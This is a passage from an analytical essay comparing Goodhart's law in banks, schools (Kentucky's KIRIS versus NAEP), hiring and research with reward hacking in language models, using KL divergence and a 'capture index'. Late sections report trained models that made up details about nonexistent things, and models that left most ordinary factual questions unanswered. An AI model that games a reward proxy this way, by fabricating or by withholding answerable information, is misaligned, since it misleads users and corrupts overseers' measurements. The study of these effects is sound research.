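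Adding up nats also gives the wrong total if we treat connected decisions as independent. In experiments where people reported repeated coin flips, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than 1 in 20 always reported the winning side. Suppose exactly 1 in 20 people do so over 40 flips and everyone else is honest. For any single flip, 52.5 percent of reports are wins, a shift of 0.00125 nats from honest reporting. Adding this up over 40 flips gives 0.05 nats. But the divergence of the complete sequences is 1.19 nats, about 24 times as large, because forty wins in a row almost never happen by chance. A bank that looks only at the overall share of suspicious accounts would similarly underestimate the shift if a few bankers opened most of them.

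Before comparing a KL value for people with one for a model, we therefore have to decide what counts as a single case. For a model, it is usually one answer to one prompt. For a banker, the nearest equivalent may be one meeting with a customer, since each meeting starts with a new request and ends with a result that the bank can score. We also have to fix the period and the outcomes we distinguish. At Wells Fargo, the fall in the funded share came to 0.044 nats per account. For a banker who opened nine accounts a day, the same shift would add up to about 25 nats in a quarter if the accounts were independent. Averages per case avoid this growth, but they are comparable only if a meeting and an answer involve similar amounts of behaviour, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

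### Where institutions really choose the best of n

In hiring, n can be a literal count of applicants. If a firm scores 50 applicants for a post and hires the one with the highest score, that is best-of-50 selection, a shift of 2.9 nats from hiring an applicant at random. If scores are normally distributed, the hired applicant's score averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, even if no applicant changes their behaviour.

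The number of applicants per post doesn't quite determine the shift. A firm that fills five posts from a single pool of 250 people also has 50 applicants per post. But if it hires the top five, each hire is a shift of about 3.5 nats, because two outstanding applicants no longer compete for the same post.

Selection can also favour gaming directly. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people saw how human and machine agents had reported earlier die rolls, then chose an agent, and they preferred dishonest ones. A manager who promotes the branch with the highest sales could also be rewarding dishonesty without knowing it, and this would not show up in a record of bonuses.

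Research has its own version of best-of-n, when a scientist tries several analyses and publishes the most striking. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, measure this in nats. They use the mutual information I between the noise in the results and the choice of which result to report. If the noise in each estimate has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average error caused by the choice is at most

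σ√(2I)

This bound has the same form as the limit on a model's gain. In one example, a scientist looks for genes whose activity is linked to weight loss and reports the strongest of 2,000 correlations. If none of the links is real and the estimates are independent, I is ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats, and the bound is 3.9 standard deviations. If the scientist instead reports one of the top 20 at random, I falls to ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

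Russo and Zou's figure for choosing the best of n is ln n, which is almost one nat higher than the KL divergence of best-of-n when n is large. Their figure measures how strongly the choice depends on all the results, whereas the KL divergence compares the winner's rank with that of a random candidate. For 20 analyses, Russo and Zou's figure is 3.0 nats and the KL divergence is 2.0 nats. Anyone who plots research and language models on the same axis has to use the same measure for both.

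The measure also shows why a simple count of analyses can mislead. A scientist who chooses one of 2,000 analyses in advance uses no information about the noise, so I is zero. The same is true if the scientist explores one half of the data and estimates the result from an independent half. If one gene has a much stronger link than the rest, it will be chosen in almost any sample, so the choice depends little on noise. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews related results for data reused in several stages, where limiting what the early stages reveal limits the bias in later ones.

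Readers of a published paper rarely know how many analyses its authors tried, but a firm can count its job applications. Even so, a higher salary may shift the baseline by attracting different people or leading applicants to exaggerate, and the count can't separate these effects from selection.

Sales, exam results and hospital diagnoses usually come with neither a count of discarded attempts nor a known honest distribution. The baseline then has to be assumed, and small errors in it can change the result greatly. Suppose 4 percent of a bank's new accounts are unauthorized when staff earn a sales bonus. If the rate without the bonus would have been 1 percent, the shift is 0.026 nats. If it would have been 2 percent, the shift is 0.008 nats, and if it would have been zero, the shift is infinite. Collecting more sales records under the same bonus would make the 4 percent estimate more precise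 but would not reduce the uncertainty about the rate without the bonus.

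## Can the comparison do without a pressure axis?

Every scale so far assigns a number to pressure. We can avoid this by plotting the true objective against the proxy. Each bonus level or training step is a point, with the gain in the proxy on the horizontal axis and the gain in the true objective on the vertical axis. As pressure increases, the organization or model moves along the curve through these points, but pressure has no axis of its own.

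If the proxy gain equals d in the made-up best-of-n curve from earlier, best-of-6 has a proxy gain of 1 and a gold gain of 0.8, and best-of-1,400 has gains of 2.5 and 1.25. At 24 million samples, the proxy gain is 4 and the gold gain is back to 0.8. On a chart of gold gain against proxy gain, these points stay in the same place whether the laboratory records pressure as n, KL divergence or hours of computing. Relabelling the bonus turned the bank's tent into the model's arch by moving points sideways, which it can't do when the bonus isn't on the chart.

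The proxy still needs a scale, and best-of-n does not determine one because it uses only the order of the scores. If the laboratory reports each score as a percentile of the baseline's answers, best-of-n picks the same answers, but the average proxy score becomes n/(n + 1). That is 86 percent for best-of-6 and 99.93 percent for best-of-1,400, so the whole decline in the gold score falls within the last 0.07 percentage points. Reinforcement learning and a bonus per sale leave less freedom in choosing the scale, because both respond to the size of the score.

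### Two training methods on one chart

Gao and colleagues' curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike on such a chart, because it leaves out the extra KL that reinforcement learning uses. But reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, and later reaches a higher peak gold score. Which method seems to game the proxy more therefore depends on where we stop optimizing.

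The new chart also separates runs that coincided when gold score was plotted against KL. At a given KL, a penalty left the gold score unchanged but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. A researcher who compares gold scores at equal KL would conclude that the penalty is harmless, while one who looks only at proxy and gold scores would conclude that it makes gaming worse.

### The capture index

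Wang and colleagues summarize such a chart in one number, using ideas from the economics of regulation. They treat the language model as a firm and the reward model as its regulator. Reward that true quality doesn't back is *rent*, which in economics can mean income that a firm gains by exploiting the rules without producing anything of value. The *capture index* is the share of the proxy gain that is rent:

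capture index = 1 − (true gain ÷ proxy gain)

The formula gives 0 if the whole gain is real, 1 if none of it is, and above 1 if true quality falls. It subtracts a ratio of two different scores, so the scores need a common unit. Wang and colleagues pooled the answers of three starting models and expressed every score in standard deviations of that pool.

The models came from three open model families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and had 1 to 2 billion parameters. For best-of-64, the index averaged 0.42 across nine pairings of model and scorer when the scorers were trained on 5,000 comparisons. It fell to 0.25 with 20,000 comparisons and 0.17 with 80,000. The number of samples stayed at 64, so the decline reflects better scorers rather than weaker optimization.

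For reinforcement learning, the researchers used only Qwen and Llama:

| Model | Scorer | Index after 600 steps | Index at 4 nats | Best-of-n index at 4 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

The negative value means that the gold score rose by more than the proxy did.

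The index averages over the whole path, so it can't be used to decide whether to stop optimizing. On the made-up curve, it is exactly 0.5 at the peak of the gold score, where further optimization brings no benefit. A proxy whose gains are always half real also has an index of 0.5, but more optimization still helps in that case. The earlier ratio of elasticities distinguishes these cases, since it is 0 at the peak and 1 on any straight line through the starting point. However, because it is 1 on every such line, it can't distinguish a proxy whose gains are 90 percent real from one whose gains are 10 percent real.

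The index also depends on how much room a model has to improve. Gao and colleagues found almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores for a small and a large language model, although the large one gained less in gold score. For example, a gap of 0.4 gives an index of 0.4 when the gold gain is 0.6, but 0.5 when the gain is only 0.4. Wang and colleagues similarly attribute Llama's high values to its weaker starting model, which they think left less room for training to improve real quality.

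### Kentucky's two tests

In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded or sanctioned schools according to their results on a state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Scores rose quickly. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz and Barron, RAND, 1998) examined how far the gains represented real learning. Teachers and principals attributed the initial gains much more to familiarity with the test and preparation for it than to improved knowledge (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, 1996).

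NAEP, a national test that didn't affect schools' rewards, can serve as an audit of gains on the state test. *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004) compares Kentucky's gains in mathematics on the two tests from 1992 to 1996, and does the same for Maine, whose state test had lower stakes. In Kentucky, the share of fourth-graders rated proficient rose from 5 to 14 percent on the state test and from 13 to 16 percent on NAEP. For eighth-graders, it rose from 13 to 28 percent on the state test and from 14 to 16 percent on NAEP.

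The capture index follows directly from these gains:

| State and grade | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Kentucky, grade 8 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Maine, grade 4 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Maine, grade 8 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Maine's gains are measured in standard deviations and Kentucky's in Cohen's h, which compares two percentages after stretching the scale near 0 and 100. If Kentucky's gains were measured in percentage points instead, its index would be 0.67 for grade 4 and 0.87 for grade 8.

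We could calculate these figures without knowing how much pressure Kentucky's schools were under, which is useful because one earlier rating put the state at the bottom of 25 and another put it near the top.

Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) describe a related sign of inflation. Researchers can express a state's pass mark as the NAEP score that the same share of pupils exceeds. If this NAEP equivalent falls while the state's test and pass mark stay the same, results have improved faster on the state test than on NAEP. If scores are normally distributed, Kentucky's fourth-grade mark was 0.52 standard deviations above NAEP's proficient mark in 1992 and only 0.09 above it in 1996. The drop of 0.43 is the difference between gains of about 0.57 standard deviations on KIRIS and 0.13 on NAEP. This method needs only percentages, so the units of the state test don't matter.

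Gaming may not explain all of the difference. Both states dropped multiple-choice questions between 1992 and 1996, and both linked each year's test to the previous year's through a small set of shared questions, so errors could accumulate. In Maine, officials held scores constant in 1995 because of the new format, and 45 points of the 60-point fourth-grade gain came the following year. A faulty link between the tests could explain such a jump at least as well as teaching to the test.

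*Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reviews how accountability can inflate scores. Schools move teaching time from untested subjects to tested ones and have pupils practise particular types of question. Some studies, though not all, find that teachers concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark. A study of unusual score patterns in Chicago concluded that about 5 percent of teachers had probably cheated. Ho and Polikoff recommend checking gains on state tests against a lower-stakes test such as NAEP. They also cite research finding that accountability raised NAEP scores, in one case by about a quarter of a standard deviation in elementary mathematics, so pressure can produce real gains alongside inflated ones.

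### What noise alone would produce

Suppose a proxy equals the truth plus an independent error, and that the truth and the error follow the same distribution. If an answer scores 2 points above average on the proxy, then by symmetry the truth and the error each contribute 1 point on average. The same argument works for any score, so the average true gain is always half the proxy gain, and a chart of one against the other is a straight line.

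Gao and colleagues give the general formula for normal distributions:

true gain = proxy gain × Var(truth) / [Var(truth) + Var(error)]

They call this *regressional* Goodhart. It involves no peak and no deliberate exploitation, because picking high scores inevitably picks some favourable errors.

With equal variances, the capture index is 0.5 in the proxy's raw units. But the proxy contains two sources of variation, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of the truth. A rise of one standard deviation in the proxy is 1.41 raw units and brings a true gain of 0.71, which gives an index of 0.29. We could also halve every proxy score, which would make the proxy an unbiased prediction of the truth:

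| Unit of the proxy | True gain per unit of proxy gain | Capture index |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Predicted true value | 1 | 0 |

All three rows describe the same optimizer choosing the same answers, and all three units are valid. The raw score is natural if the proxy counts sales, and the prediction is natural if someone has already corrected the proxy for its errors. Gao and colleagues made a similar correction by rescaling their reward models to predict preferences better, so an index from their charts couldn't be compared with one from Wang and colleagues' study.

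Leaving out the pressure axis therefore moves the problem of finding a common unit to the outcomes. Measuring outcomes in standard deviations only partly solves it, because standard deviations depend on the population. If Wang and colleagues had added a fourth, much weaker family to their pool, and the gold models had separated it from the rest more sharply than the proxies did, the gold unit would have grown more than the proxy unit. Every positive index would then have changed, even though the training runs were the same.

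When proxy and truth are both measured in standard deviations, the noise model predicts an index of 1 minus their correlation. Wang and colleagues report correlations of 0.713 and 0.708 for the scorers they used in reinforcement learning, so noise alone would give an index of about 0.29. The best-of-n values at 4 nats are close to this, averaging 0.31. The check is rough because best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, while the correlations may include differences between prompts.

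Noise doesn't explain the reinforcement-learning results. In one run the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, whereas under the noise model it would have stayed constant. Training can find answers that hardly occurred before, and the correlation among the old answers may not hold for the new ones. The bend in the curve is also better evidence than any single index, because changing the unit or zero of either axis can't bend a straight line. The falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments likewise rule out this simple kind of noise as the only cause.

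Schools need a different benchmark because teachers mostly try to raise the scores of pupils they already have, and they can't select for lucky guesses. If better teaching adds the same amount to every pupil's knowledge, scores on a noisy test and a perfect one rise equally in raw units, and the index is 0. Measured in standard deviations, the noisy test appears to rise less because its standard deviation is larger, and the index is −0.41 if noise and knowledge have equal variance. The same imperfect measure can therefore raise the index when a process selects on its errors and lower it when people genuinely improve, so we shouldn't subtract 0.29 from both Kentucky's index and a model's to remove the effect of noise.

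### When the audit is another proxy

NAEP also has errors. Between 1994 and 1998, Kentucky's average in fourth-grade reading rose by 5.9 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Wise notes that the share of pupils whom the state excluded from NAEP rose from 3.9 to 8.9 percent over the same period. If the additional excluded pupils would have scored 35 points below the others on average, the gain would shrink to about 4.1 points, which is roughly at the threshold of statistical significance. Those pupils had no NAEP scores, so Wise estimated the effect of excluding them from results on KIRIS, the test that NAEP was supposed to audit.

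The index also depends on what the audit test covers. Kentucky based its test framework on NAEP's, so some coaching for KIRIS could have raised NAEP scores too, which would make the index too low. But NAEP doesn't follow any one state's curriculum, so if pupils really learned something that only the state test covered, the index would count it as inflation.

Later outcomes may be closer to what parents and governments want from schools. Ho and Polikoff describe a study which found that Texas high schools at risk of a "Low Performing" label raised their scores on the state exam, and that their pupils later completed college more often and earned more at 25. At higher-performing schools, accountability had a negative effect, which the researchers attributed to schools moving weak pupils into categories exempt from testing. Earnings are harder to coach for than a second test, but using them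 brings back the problem of units, because we can't subtract a ratio of dollars to exam points from 1.

In a laboratory, the gold score stops being an independent check once it enters training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a Qwen model and a Qwen scorer. In one condition they audited 2 percent of the answers, replacing the proxy score with the gold score and adding a large fine for rent. In another they trained on the lower of two proxy scores. Separate judge models then compared the final answers with those of the starting model:

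| Training signal | Capture index | Judges prefer the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 0.41 | 66.6% |
| Proxy with rare audits | 0.20 | 67.2% |
| Lower of two proxies | 0.22 | 61.4% |
| Gold score | −0.26 | 75.7% |

Rare audits halved the index but barely changed the judges' verdict. Taking the lower of two proxy scores also nearly halved the index, but the judges preferred the results of ordinary training. A school system that added NAEP scores to its reward formula could likewise lower its index without teaching pupils much more.

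The last row is negative because the optimizer targeted the gold score and the proxy lagged behind it, which has little to do with honesty. With a correlation of 0.71, the noise model predicts an index of 1 − 1/0.71, or about −0.4. The index therefore depends partly on which measure the optimizer targeted.

### Small gains make unstable ratios

When the proxy has barely moved, small errors can change the index by a large amount. Suppose 70 percent of every gain is real, so the index should be 0.3. Suppose also that each measured gain may be off by 0.05 standard deviations in either direction.

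| Proxy gain | True gain | Lowest index | Highest index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −1.4 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | −0.13 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Wang and colleagues calculate the index only for proxy gains of at least 0.25, so at step 10 it was undefined for all three runs with a Llama model and a Llama scorer. This rule removes the worst cases but also the earliest part of training, which may most resemble a modest bonus.

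Kentucky's proxy gains were larger, but its NAEP gains were small and not statistically significant. The estimated NAEP gain for fourth-graders was 3 percentage points, but at the 95 percent level the data are compatible with anything from zero to 6. Even if we treat the 9-point gain on the state test as exact, the index could be anywhere from 0.33 to 1. For eighth-graders it could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1. The eighth-grade figure is good evidence that most of the gain didn't carry over to NAEP, but the fourth-grade figure is much weaker evidence.

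### Equal ratios at unequal pressures

The index is the same at every point on a straight line. Under the noise model, best-of-4 and best-of-60,000 both have an index of 0.29, although the first is 0.64 nats from the baseline and the second is 10. The index also stays the same if a bank halves its bonus and both gains halve, even though half as many customers end up with accounts they didn't want.

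In Wang and colleagues' results, best-of-64 with the weakest scorers had an average capture index of 0.42, at a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats. Reinforcement learning on the Qwen models ended with indexes of 0.41 and 0.43, at 112 to 119 nats. A chart showing only capture indexes would place these processes side by side.

We also cannot infer the incentive from the ratio. Lee and colleagues describe Kentucky's test as having higher stakes than Maine's. If stakes determined the ratio, Kentucky's should be higher in both grades, but it is higher only in grade 8. Factors other than incentives affect the ratio, including the size of the proxy, the quality of the test and the room for real improvement.

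Two runs with nearly the same index may also produce very different kinds of gaming. The Qwen models trained against the Qwen scorer, with an index of 0.41, almost always made up details about nonexistent things. Those trained against the Llama scorer, with an index of 0.43, did so in only 17 percent of cases, but they left 67 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

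Reporting the proxy gain alongside the index would at least show how much optimization had occurred in each case. Kentucky's fourth-graders gained about 0.57 standard deviations on the state test. Wang and colleagues' Qwen models gained roughly 2 on the Qwen scorer, judging by their final gold scores and index. Comparing Kentucky's index of 0.75 with the models' 0.41 therefore compares a small proxy gain with a much larger one. Comparing both at a gain of half a standard deviation would be fairer, but the standard deviation reflects differences between children in one case and between a computer's answers in the other.
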